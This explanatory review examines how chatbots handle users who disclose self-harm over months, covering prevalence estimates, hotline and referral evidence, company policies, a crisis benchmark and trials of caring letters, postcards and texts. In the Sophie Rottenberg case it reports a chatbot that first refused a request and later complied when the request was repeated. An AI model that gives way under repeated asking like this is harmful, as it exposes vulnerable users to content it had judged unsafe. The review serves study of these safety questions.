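# How conversational AI should respond to self-harm disclosures that persist over long relationships

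## What is a persistent self-harm disclosure, and how common is it?

Self-harm is deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the person's intent. People who harm themselves or think about suicide may tell nobody, or they may tell a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. Some now tell a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A persistent disclosure is one that the user returns to with the same chatbot over many sessions, for weeks or months. It poses a different problem from a single alarming message because the user has probably already seen the crisis number and continues to talk to the chatbot about self-harm.

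### Self-harm, suicidal thoughts and intent

The definition above follows British usage. NICE's *Terms used in this guideline*, the glossary to England's official guidance on self-harm, has nearly the same wording, and *The Lancet Commission on self-harm*, an international review by Moran, Chandler and colleagues (2024), uses it too. American researchers tend to divide self-harm by intent, a difference that *Prevalence and Correlates of Self-Harm in the German General Population* notes. They distinguish non-suicidal self-injury, which is deliberate self-injury without intent to die, from a suicide attempt, which *Recent advances in understanding and managing self-harm in adolescents* defines as potentially self-injurious behaviour with at least some intent to die.

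There are arguments for both definitions. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists non-suicidal self-injury as a condition that needs further research, and defenders of the category hope it will lead to more work on treatment. The British objection is that intent is hard to determine. Millard and Ougrin (2017), in *Narrative Matters*, a short history of the British term, have to keep a separate category for self-harm with undetermined intent. Moran and colleagues add that motives change over time, and report a worry that busy services will turn away anyone labelled "non-suicidal". The broad definition seems the safer starting point for a chatbot, because it has only what the user types, and someone who wrote about self-injury in March may mean something different by it in June.

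Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead but doesn't think of acting on the wish, and active when they think of ending their own life. A plan adds some idea of how or when. Intent is how strongly the person means to act, and it can stay low even when the desire to die is high.

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) place these states on a spectrum from self-harm to relieve emotional pain to a suicide attempt. They warn that people do not progress along it step by step and can move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation. Moran and colleagues write that for some people, self-harm without suicidal intent is a means of coping and even a way of staying alive, so it is not always an early stage of something worse.

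### Short episodes, long histories

*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly suicidal thoughts changed in 105 adults who had had such thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, they used a phone app to rate, from 0 to 10, their desire and intent to kill themselves "right now". Some prompts came hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour. Across 20,255 completed surveys, periods of elevated desire or intent lasted one to three hours on average, and intent faded faster than desire. Current intent helped predict later intent for two or three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours.

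With widely spaced prompts alone, the researchers would have estimated that a severe spell of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours; the bursts of frequent prompts lowered the estimate to 1.4 hours. Of the 31 participants who ever reported high intent, six did so only in the ten-minute surveys. A chatbot has a worse sample than either, since it gets information only when the user chooses to write. If a user seems calm at noon, that is weak evidence about how they felt the night before or will feel that night.

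Yet the same people had experienced suicidal thoughts on a median of 1,825 days in their lives, the equivalent of five years. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a third of people with suicidal ideation still have it after two years. So an episode may end before anyone responds to it, while the tendency to have episodes lasts for years. In a chat log, that pattern would appear as a persistent disclosure.

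### The limits of prediction

Past self-harm is one of the strongest predictors of later suicide. According to Moran and colleagues, about 16% of people who self-harm do so again, non-fatally, within a year, and 1.6% of those who present to hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year. That death rate is far above the general population's. Still, more than 98% of these patients do not die by suicide in that year, and nobody has found a good way to predict who will.

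*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs that look for patterns in data such as health records. For suicide, the algorithms flagged 45% of the people who later died and correctly did not flag 95% of those who did not. Among 100,000 patients of whom 700 will die by suicide, the base rate used in the review, the algorithm would flag 315 of those 700 and miss 385, so most of the deaths would occur among people it rated low risk. It would also flag 5% of everybody else, or 4,965 people, so only about 6% of the people it flags would die by suicide. The review calculates that in the general population, where suicide is much rarer, one in every thousand people flagged by a similarly accurate test would die by suicide.

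Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, and health records differ from months of conversation. A chatbot can also do something easier than forecasting a death, which is recognising what someone is expressing now. But the review is evidence against any design that gives users a risk score and reserves the real help for high scorers. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare.

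### The parts of a chatbot

The model is the trained program that produces the replies. It works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time, which holds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the newest message. Text that has dropped out of the window cannot affect the reply. A new chat starts without the old one unless the product has memory across sessions, meaning stored notes or excerpts that the software puts back into the window. Products often run a classifier alongside the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. When the classifier flags something, a crisis banner shows places to find human support, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. According to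 Anthropic's help page, the banner may also offer a digital safety plan.

Each part can fail separately. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated how severe a message was. The company was also still researching how to get an appropriate response when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, which is the normal case for persistent disclosure.

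### How many people

The usual source for prevalence is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

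*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, applied the user percentage to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. The Australian Psychological Society had earlier used 800 million users and got 1.2 million. The results differ only because the user counts differ, so the higher figure is not evidence that distress has grown.

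OpenAI called the estimate an initial analysis that might change materially. It also said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Because these cases are so rare, even a small error rate among the other 99.85% of users can inflate the total a lot. But the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Someone who writes every night for half a year about wishing not to exist, or about self-injury with no wish to die, might never be counted. Many persistent disclosures are probably like this.

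The weekly figure also doesn't show how many users come back. If it were 1.35 million in every week of a year, the yearly total could range from 1.35 million people, if the same people wrote each week, to about 70 million, if nobody wrote in more than one week. The share who are persistent disclosers could therefore be anywhere between all and none, and OpenAI's post doesn't include a number for returning users that would narrow the range. Clinical findings on how long suicidal thoughts last make it likely that many users return, but this is an inference from patients and research volunteers.

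We can't estimate how common these disclosures are from health service records either. Moran and colleagues count at least 14 million episodes of self-harm a year worldwide, but consider this a serious underestimate because most people who self-harm never go to a clinical service. Some of these people presumably write to chatbots.

### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked in public health policy in Washington. In the autumn of 2024, according to NPR, she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, who helped her find a therapist and doctors. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents and best friend had not known how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT.

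The woman in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) used the chatbot mostly for ordinary things, such as recipes, cover letters and puppy names. She had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it that she was having suicidal thoughts. It praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included talking to a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. She went back to the chatbot "over and over" for support, but it is unclear whether she followed its advice or ever contacted 988.

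That list is a decent answer to one message from a stranger, but a much worse one in a conversation that lasted months. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and said that the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have begun by asking what the thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before them. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. A crisis counsellor who hears from someone once has little chance to find out what came of earlier advice, but the chatbot had months to do so. The length of the conversation also created a danger, because the chatbot at first refused a request but later complied when Rottenberg repeated it.

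Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, does not believe that ChatGPT caused the death, Chatterjee reports, but she thinks that without it her daughter would have shown more of her distress to real people and might still be alive. This is plausible but can't be tested, because the log fits equally well whether the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in others or she would have confided in no one anyway. The case also reached the news because it ended in a death. People who disclose for months and recover are rarely reported on, so even a large collection of news cases can't show how these relationships usually turn out.

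### How to read a trial

To test whether a referral or a treatment helps, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they assign people at random to the new treatment or to usual care, which is whatever they would have received anyway. With enough participants, the groups will be about the same in age, severity, family support and everything else, so a large difference in outcome probably comes from the treatment. Usual care varies a good deal, though. A follow-up call adds less at a hospital that already phones every patient than at one that sends people home with a leaflet.

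Studies often report results as an odds ratio. In an invented trial with 500 people in each group, 75 people under usual care and 50 people given the new treatment harm themselves again within a year. The odds of repetition are 75 to 425 under usual care, or 0.176, and 50 to 450 with the treatment, or 0.111. Dividing 0.111 by 0.176 gives an odds ratio of 0.63. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 means fewer repeats with the treatment. The odds are 37% lower with the treatment, but the risk is only a third lower, at 10% instead of 15%, which means five fewer people in every hundred harm themselves again.

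The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.43 to 0.92, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.) The whole interval is below 1, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. With only 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the odds ratio would still be 0.63, but the interval would run from 0.27 to 1.48. That range includes both a large benefit and harm, so the result would not prove that the treatment fails.

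A trial of this size would have too few deaths to show whether a treatment prevents suicide. At the 1.6% yearly rate after a hospital visit for self-harm, there would be about eight suicides in each group of the hypothetical trial. Researchers therefore tend to measure repeat self-harm, suicide attempts or suicidal ideation scores, but an improvement in any of these doesn't show that the treatment prevents deaths.

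## What does a hotline referral achieve, and what does it leave undone?

Showing someone a crisis number helps only if they use it and the line then helps them. There is better evidence for the lines themselves than for showing people the number. People who reach a counsellor usually seem less distressed by the end of the call, but most people who see a number on a screen don't seem to use it.

### What happens on a call

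*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of services that suicidal adults can use without a referral or a long wait. Nine were about telephone lines and seven about text-based services. Distress or suicidal thoughts fell during the contact in almost every service where researchers measured them, including a Taiwanese hotline with records on 63,696 callers. On the American veterans' line, independent coders compared the first and last parts of 647 calls and heard less distress and suicidal urgency at the end. The exception was a moderated Dutch forum where users talked to each other. Of 106 users surveyed, 35% felt better afterwards, 12% felt worse and the rest reported no change.

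Most of these studies compare callers before and after the call, with no comparison group, so they can't rule out that some callers would have improved anyway. People tend to ring when they feel worst, and Coppersmith and colleagues found that severe spells of suicidal desire or intent usually pass within a few hours. Callers may also tell a kind counsellor that they feel better just to be polite. In one of the American studies, which monitored 1,507 calls, callers ended up less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful if their counsellor had taken a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training. That result is harder to attribute to time alone, because improvement over time shouldn't depend on the counsellor's training.

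Randomised evidence is scarce, partly because a trial of the line itself would have to leave some suicidal callers unanswered. Callers are also often anonymous, so researchers can't find them a month later, and such a trial would have too few deaths to compare. Randomising additions to a line, such as training or follow-up calls, is more feasible, and Spahn and colleagues ask for randomised trials where possible.

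Less is known about what happens after the caller hangs up. In a study of 376 callers to the American lifeline, 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral later used mental health care. In another study, researchers interviewed 550 people who had received follow-up calls from the lifeline, and 79% said the follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves. But these people had accepted the calls and agreed to an interview, and nobody can know what they would have done otherwise.

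After the 988 Lifeline replaced an older ten-digit number in July 2022, Patel and colleagues at Harvard studied whether suicide deaths changed. They used American death records going back to 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between the launch and the end of 2024 (HealthDay, *launch of 988 lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens*, 2026). The actual number was 35,529, which is 11% below the projected 39,901, according to AJMC (2026), a health-care news site. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in states with low uptake.

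The difference between states is what we would expect if 988 saves lives. But deaths also fell well below the projection in states where relatively few extra people called, which suggests that a good part of the national drop had other causes. The gap of nearly eight percentage points between the two groups of states is perhaps a better guess at what heavy use of 988 added. That guess assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, and it could be too low because the low-uptake states got 988 too. So there is moderate evidence that an easier number with more people answering it prevents some deaths among the young, but it doesn't follow that showing the number to a particular person will make them call.

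### How many people use a number on a screen?

The best direct test took place on Koko, an app where people post about something stressful and other users reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), followed 1,580 users whose posts the app had flagged as a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then used the app as usual. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and anyone who did not answer "very likely" got a menu of common worries. Tapping a worry brought up a two- or three-sentence reply. Someone afraid of a police visit, for example, read that such visits are very rare.

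Only 22% said they were very likely to use the services. Typically about 11 hours later, participants reported whether they had tried any of them. In the control group, 39.8% said they had, compared with 48.9% in the group that got the extra questions. That is one more person reporting that they used a service for every 11 who got the extra questions.

That would be a good result for a few lines of text, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had used nothing, the figures would be 16.1% and 20.5%. The share of people who act on a plain list could therefore be anywhere from about 16% to 40%, or outside that range if those who didn't answer differed in some other way. Participants also reported the outcome themselves, and Morris co-founded Koko.

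Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) then tried something similar in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, on the website of the Dutch national helpline, 113. Around 3,800 people a month complete the site's self-test for suicidal thoughts and 70% score high, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The team randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who did not expect to contact the helpline. Everyone first picked a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read general advice, and half read a message that addressed their reason and quoted counsellors and someone who had sought help. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, against 35.7% of those with the general advice. There was no sign of a benefit (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.64 to 1.18), though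 people who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to get in touch later.

Koko's version may have seemed to work when the Dutch one didn't because a click is a stricter measure than self-report, or because the two trials tested different things. Koko asked its control group about their crisis but not about whether they would use the services, while both Dutch groups had to say how likely they were to make contact and what was stopping them. If being asked prompts people to make contact and the prepared answer adds little, that would explain both results. Jaroszewski and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own trial, and found that it made no difference which worries people tapped on or how many. This is a guess from two trials, but it fits the Dutch click-through rate. At least 22% of everyone randomised clicked through to the helpline, compared with the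 website's usual rate of under 10%. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", so people had to choose.

Koko later tried giving people something to do immediately. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) studied three exercises of five to eight minutes, which Tumblr users completed 6,179 times in a year. One of them, Project SAVE, was for teenagers who had recently harmed themselves. It explained how a change in behaviour can change feelings, offered other ways to cope, and asked the user to write advice for someone else. Measured in standard deviations of people's individual changes, self-hate fell by 0.67 and the wish to stop self-harm rose by 0.40. The other two exercises reduced hopelessness by 0.81 and 0.88.

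These changes are moderate to large, but the study had no control group, measured people again only minutes later, and counted only those who finished, who were between a quarter and just over half of those who started. Better support comes from an earlier randomised trial of a 30-minute version of Project SAVE with 565 young people. It reduced self-hate and increased the wish to stop self-harming more than another activity did, again measured straight afterwards. A stronger wish to stop may not lead someone to stop. Still, the exercises reach people who will never ring anyone, and a chatbot could offer one in the same message as a crisis number.

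### Why people do not call

Koko users who were not likely to use the services could give more than one reason: 53% said that they just wanted to chat, 43% feared that someone would call the police, and 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense. One in five did not trust professionals. In the Dutch trial, where participants had to choose one reason, the most common was that their problems weren't serious enough, at 27%. Another 19% were scared to talk about their feelings, and 11% were scared that people would find out. The participants had severe suicidal thoughts, so those who said their problems weren't serious enough were misjudging them, or perhaps were ashamed.

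The fears have some basis. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that some avoid helplines because a call might end in an involuntary psychiatric hold. They also heard that a police visit is more dangerous for some minorities. They describe a vicious cycle in which bad experiences with hospitals or police make people less likely to ask for help again. Teenagers also worry that an adult will tell their parents.

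A phone number doesn't help with any of this. Facts can ease some fears, if they are true where the user lives, but "I just want to chat" is a preference rather than a misconception, and a chatbot already satisfies it. In the Koko results, 14% to 19% of those who answered the follow-up had used a crisis text line, but only about 5% had used a phone hotline. Someone typing to a chatbot at night may well prefer to keep typing, so it seems sensible to put the text line first.

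Instead of just giving someone a number, a helper can make the connection for them, which is called a warm handoff. For example, a doctor might walk a patient down the corridor and introduce them to a therapist. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But those handoffs were between human professionals, and the patients had not necessarily thought about suicide. Whether software can make a warm handoff is an open question.

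Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log, described to Psychiatric Times (2025) how a chatbot might hand someone over to a crisis line. It would first work out whether the person plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis, it would offer to help them get through the next ten minutes and connect them with 988. She also wants chatbot companies to help fund crisis services so that people are available to take these handoffs. The design is reasonable and the obvious next candidate for a randomised trial. But it makes calling easier, not more appealing, so it would probably most help people who are willing to talk but can't face dialling.

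### Stopping at the number, or going on talking

Companies disagree about what a chatbot should do after giving a hotline number. Saltz and Leibowicz compared their policies as of February 2026. Google's Gemini app was supposed to redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation when it classified a prompt as very likely to be about self-harm or suicide. OpenAI had ChatGPT acknowledge the person's feelings, point to professional care and offer "grounding" exercises, which direct attention to what the person can see, hear or touch. Anthropic showed a banner with crisis resources and allowed the conversation to continue. xAI's Grok gave out crisis resources, though reportedly not every time. Meta left much of the decision to the developers who build on its Llama models, and DeepSeek had published no policy on the subject. Saltz and Leibowicz found no company that connected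 a user in danger of self-harm directly to a human helper.

By June, Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* had sorted the responses in use into six types. It still listed as unsolved what to do about users who would rather talk to the AI than be handed off.

The argument for stopping at the referral rests mostly on the risks of continuing. A model limited to a fixed message can't agree with someone's hopelessness or give in to a repeatedly rephrased request. It also stays out of a clinician's role. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* sets the same limit for people who run online communities, telling them to support a person at risk and connect them with help, but not to act as mental health professionals. For young users, The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls for systems to refuse any talk of methods,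 including in role-play, and to redirect to real-world help every time.

None of that requires the model to stop talking afterwards. It can refuse to discuss methods and still ask how the evening has been, and the 988 guidance calls for support as well as connection. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful because it abandons them. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, worries that cautious lawyers might ban any answer to a question containing the word "suicide." "That's not what we want," he says in FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*.

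When disclosures persist, the case for continuing the conversation seems stronger, since a user who wants to talk and is refused can open another app or stop mentioning self-harm. But that case depends on the model staying safe over a long conversation, and a company that can't show its model does so has a decent reason to end the conversation early.

### Chatbots that notice distress and refer badly

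*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October 2026, reported on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. That research is almost certainly *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from Scale AI that came out the same month. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and a checklist for each of what a good reply should contain. The researchers ran 25 leading models through all of the conversations. A panel of three AI models, at least one of which was also among the 25, marked the replies. The researchers had first checked this kind of marking against clinicians' judgements on a sample.

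The median model scored 71.4% of the available marks and the best scored 88.4%. Nearly all the models were good at avoiding harmful content and moralising, but they were much worse at calming the situation down, where the median score was 46%. The models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 35.3% of those, they then missed at least one action on the resources checklist, such as naming a particular service or safety step.

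A missed action rarely meant that the user got no referral. Rein and colleagues looked closely at 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that 94.5% included some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. If the sample is typical, only about 2% of the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis contained no route to help. The more common fault was a generic or incomplete referral. Models scored about the same whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it or acting on it. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, and it did so far more often when the user was agitated than when the user was planning suicide.

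Two features of the test matter for people who disclose self-harm over months. First, it ran the models without the apps around them, so a crisis banner like Anthropic's would not have counted. Second, the markers looked only at the last reply. Most of the longer conversations had three user messages, and in 21% of those examined closely, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. That is arguably a fault in a three-message conversation, but over three months the same rule would favour a chatbot that repeats the hotline number in every reply.

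### The tenth referral

None of these studies gave the same person the same referral repeatedly, so we can only infer what the tenth one does. It probably does very little, and selection alone could explain why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 users have a 50% chance of calling after any referral they see, and the other 80 have a 1% chance. The first referral gets about 11 people to call. After nine referrals, nearly all of the first group have called, so those who have never called come almost entirely from the second. The tenth referral then gets about 1% of them to call, even though no individual's chance of responding has changed.

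The best argument for keeping the hotline number in view is that real people change from one night to the next. Someone who has ignored it nine times may want it on the tenth night, when their intent is higher or a friend isn't answering. The number takes up only a line of text, and the user shouldn't have to search for it. It is probably worth repeating, but probably not in a reply that contains little else. Such a reply may even do harm if the user learns that mentioning self-harm ends the conversation and stops mentioning it. This is also an inference, though it is consistent with the number of Koko users who said they only wanted to chat.

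The user may not have ignored the other nine. They may have called, disliked what happened and returned to the chatbot, or they may have been too ashamed to call. A chatbot can find out which by asking what happened last time, and the Koko trial offers weak evidence that the question itself helps.

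## What do trials of brief contact interventions show?

In a brief contact intervention, someone contacts a person a few times after a crisis by letter, postcard, call or message. A hotline number, by contrast, leaves the next step to the person in distress. The gentlest version is the caring contact, a message that expresses concern without requesting anything in return. The trial results are encouraging on the whole, but different trials found improvements in different outcomes. In one, fewer people died by suicide, but just as many attempted it. In another, about as many people harmed themselves again, but they did so less often. In a small pilot, self-harm was more common among those who received the letters.

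### Letters to people who had refused treatment

Brief contact interventions go back to Jerome Motto, a Californian psychiatrist who saw many suicidal patients drop out of care as soon as they left hospital. He wrote letters to former patients with lines such as "We hope things are going well for you", and they didn't have to reply. According to The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* (2026), he was inspired partly by letters he had received during the Second World War, which had helped him feel remembered.

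The trial involved 843 people who had been in hospital in San Francisco and had refused further treatment. Motto's team randomly assigned them to receive either no contact or letters at least four times a year for five years. The full report, *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (2001), reports that after two years, 7 of the 389 people who got letters had died by suicide (1.8%), compared with 16 of the 454 who got none (3.5%). *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy*, a conference abstract by Motto and Bostrom on the same trial, adds that the letter group had the lower suicide rate in all five years of contact and that the two groups' rates converged once the letters stopped.

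The letters may have protected people for as long as they kept coming. But the early gap is based on only 23 deaths, so it may have been partly due to luck, and such a gap tends to shrink as more deaths accumulate. The trial can't separate these explanations. It is still unusually relevant to persistent disclosure because everyone in it had turned down the help they were offered, as many people who keep talking to a chatbot about self-harm presumably have.

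### Fewer deaths, but as many attempts

The World Health Organization ran a much larger trial with 1,867 people who came to emergency departments after a suicide attempt in five cities, one each in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Half received usual care, and the other half also had a one-hour information session followed by nine phone calls or visits over 18 months.

Fleischmann and colleagues reported the deaths in 2008. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* (Inagaki, Kawashima and colleagues, 2019) lists 2 suicides among the 872 people in the contact group whom the researchers could trace, against 18 among 827 under usual care. At face value, that is one fewer death for about every 51 people contacted, a very large effect for such a modest programme.

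The real difference in suicides may be smaller than the recorded 2 in the contact group and 18 under usual care. The researchers lost track of 118 people under usual care but only 50 in the contact group, presumably because regular calls make people easier to find. That alone can't explain the result, since about 16 of those 50 would have to have died by suicide to make the groups equal, even if none of the missing 118 had. But the contact group had more deaths from other causes, 9 compared with 4 under usual care. If some suicides were recorded under another cause, the real gap is narrower. Deaths from any cause, which are harder to misclassify, numbered 11 in the contact group and 22 under usual care.

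The contacts also made no difference to repeat attempts. Bertolote, Fleischmann and colleagues, in *Repetition of suicide attempts*, found that 7.6% of the contact group and 7.5% of the usual care group attempted suicide again within 18 months. The contact group may have had fewer deaths because people got help sooner after an attempt, or because their attempts were less dangerous. The two groups' deaths may also have come to light in different ways. The hospitals were in low- and middle-income countries, where nine contacts may add more than they would in a system with better aftercare, so it would be rash to expect the same drop in deaths elsewhere.

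### Postcards, and the patients who come back most often

In *Postcards from the EDge project*, Carter, Clover and colleagues (2005) cut Motto's schedule to eight postcards, each in a sealed envelope. The first arrived a month after discharge and the last at 12 months. The trial covered 772 patients whom a hospital in Newcastle, Australia, had treated for self-poisoning.

Similar proportions of people came back with and without postcards (15.1% and 17.3%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the postcard group came back less often, with 101 repeat episodes in the year compared with 192 in the control group. The incidence rate ratio, which compares the average number of episodes per person, was 0.55 (interval 0.35 to 0.87). *Postcards from the EDge* (2013) repeated the count after five years and found a ratio of 0.54, with 252 readmissions in the postcard group and 484 in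 the control group. The share of people with any readmission still barely differed, and there were five suicides in the postcard group and six in the control group.

Over five years, the control group had 232 more readmissions than the postcard group, and women with three or more readmissions account for 226 of that difference. The 25 such women in the control group had 345 readmissions, and the 16 in the postcard group had 119. The researchers used a statistical model suited to such skewed counts, but with so few women, it is hard to know whether the postcards helped the most frequent attenders or whether more of them were assigned by chance to the control group, which was 74% women, compared with 62% in the postcard group.

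A trial in Christchurch, New Zealand, shows how differences that existed before a trial can look like a benefit of the intervention. The researchers tested six postcards and stopped early, with 327 of a planned 700 people, because the interim results looked good. The postcard group made 87 repeat visits for self-harm, compared with 136 in the slightly larger control group. The researchers then found that the postcard group had also made about half as many visits per person in the year before the trial. After they adjusted for this, the total number of visits no longer differed between the groups.

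In the Newcastle trial, the five-year ratio was 0.39 (0.18 to 0.81) among the 129 patients who had been in hospital for self-poisoning before the trial, compared with a non-significant 0.76 among everyone else. Carter and colleagues had not expected patients with a history to respond to such a slight intervention. These patients are the trial's closest match to people who repeatedly disclose self-harm. But the subgroup is small and the researchers picked it out afterwards, so the result is a hint at most.

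The largest postcard trial enrolled 2,300 patients from a Tehran hospital that specialises in poisoning. The postcard group received eight cards over a year and another on their birthday, signed by doctors who promised to answer any reply. After 12 months, 3.0% of the postcard group reported another suicide attempt, compared with 5.1% of the control group, or one fewer person for every 46 who were sent cards. Fewer also reported suicidal thoughts (29% compared with 42%). Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues (2015) found that both differences persisted in the second year, after the cards had stopped.

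These outcomes are less reliable than hospital records because a psychologist who knew which group each person was in collected them, almost always by phone. The result for attempts would no longer be statistically significant if, among the people who dropped out, those sent postcards had done slightly worse than those who weren't. Over two years there were eight suicides in the postcard group and four in the control group, a difference that is also compatible with chance. The cards had no effect on self-cutting in either year, so even the most successful postcard trial doesn't support using them for people who injure themselves with no wish to die.

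Other postcard trials have been less successful. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2013), in *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan*, randomised 761 people who had attempted suicide and saw no clear reduction in further attempts over six months. Their control group already had case managers, so a card had less to add. *Can receipt of a regular postcard reduce suicide-related behaviour* describes a trial with people aged 15 to 24 at risk of suicide who had asked a mental health service for help but had not got a place. They received a card every month for a year and liked the cards, but the cards had no clear effect on suicidal behaviour.

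### Calls, texts and emails

In France, Vaiva and colleagues (2006) had psychiatrists phone patients once, either one month or three months after they left an emergency department. According to the counts in Inagaki and colleagues' review, 16.3% of those assigned to the one-month call attempted suicide again, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to the three-month call and 18.9% of those assigned to no call. These differences could all be due to chance.

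*Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, a later review, gives a much better result for the one-month call, 12% against 22%, but the 12% covers only the patients the psychiatrists reached. People who answer the phone and agree to talk may already be doing better than those who don't, so the comparison no longer has the benefit of randomisation. A company would have the same problem if it compared users who reply to a check-in message with users who ignore it.

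Vaiva's group then tried fitting the contact to the person. In their second trial, people who had attempted suicide for the first time got a card with a crisis number, and people with earlier attempts got a phone call. The protocol, *ALGOS*, added four monthly postcards for anyone who couldn't be reached, refused further care or sounded in difficulty on the phone. The study ran in 23 French hospitals with about a thousand patients, and *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019) calls the trial's main analysis inconclusive. In a Swedish trial of calls at four and eight months, 14 of 83 people in the call group attempted suicide again, as did 15 of 89 in the group without calls, or about 17% of each.

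The worst result came from Manchester. In *Messages from Manchester*, Kapur, Gunnell and colleagues (2013) gave a leaflet, two early phone calls and a series of letters over 12 months to half of 66 adults who had come to hospital after self-harm. Within the year, 11 of them (34.4%) harmed themselves again, compared with 4 (12.5%) of those under usual treatment, an odds ratio of about 3.7 with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 13. The pilot was too small to establish that the letters did harm, but it does count against the common assumption that a kind message can't hurt. A company that sends such messages to vulnerable users should look for harm as carefully as for benefit.

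Text messages have had one fairly promising trial. Comtois and colleagues (2019) recruited 658 American soldiers and marines who were having suicidal thoughts, and sent half 11 caring texts over a year. The texts made no clear difference to current suicidal thoughts or to incidents that led to a hospital admission or medical evacuation, which were the two main outcomes. But 9.0% of those who got texts attempted suicide during the year, compared with 14.9% of the others. This was a secondary outcome, and about 30% of participants were missing at follow-up. Measuring several outcomes also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so this finding should be tested in another trial.

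Luxton and colleagues (2020) tested two years of caring emails with service members and veterans who had been in a psychiatric hospital, and found no clear effect on suicide deaths or readmissions. Even with well over a thousand participants, the trial could easily have missed a real reduction in deaths.

Newer trials mostly use texts as well. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* (2025) sets out a schedule of 28 to 30 messages in a year. They come daily for three days, then weekly, fortnightly and monthly, with extra messages for birthdays, local events and the anniversary of a loss. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* (2025) is the protocol for a trial with 510 American veterans and service members. The researchers plan to measure whether the texts make people feel they matter and are connected to others, which would finally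 test the usual explanation for why caring contacts work. In Tehran, people who remembered receiving more cards were no less likely to attempt suicide, so the number of messages may not be what matters most.

### Putting the trials together

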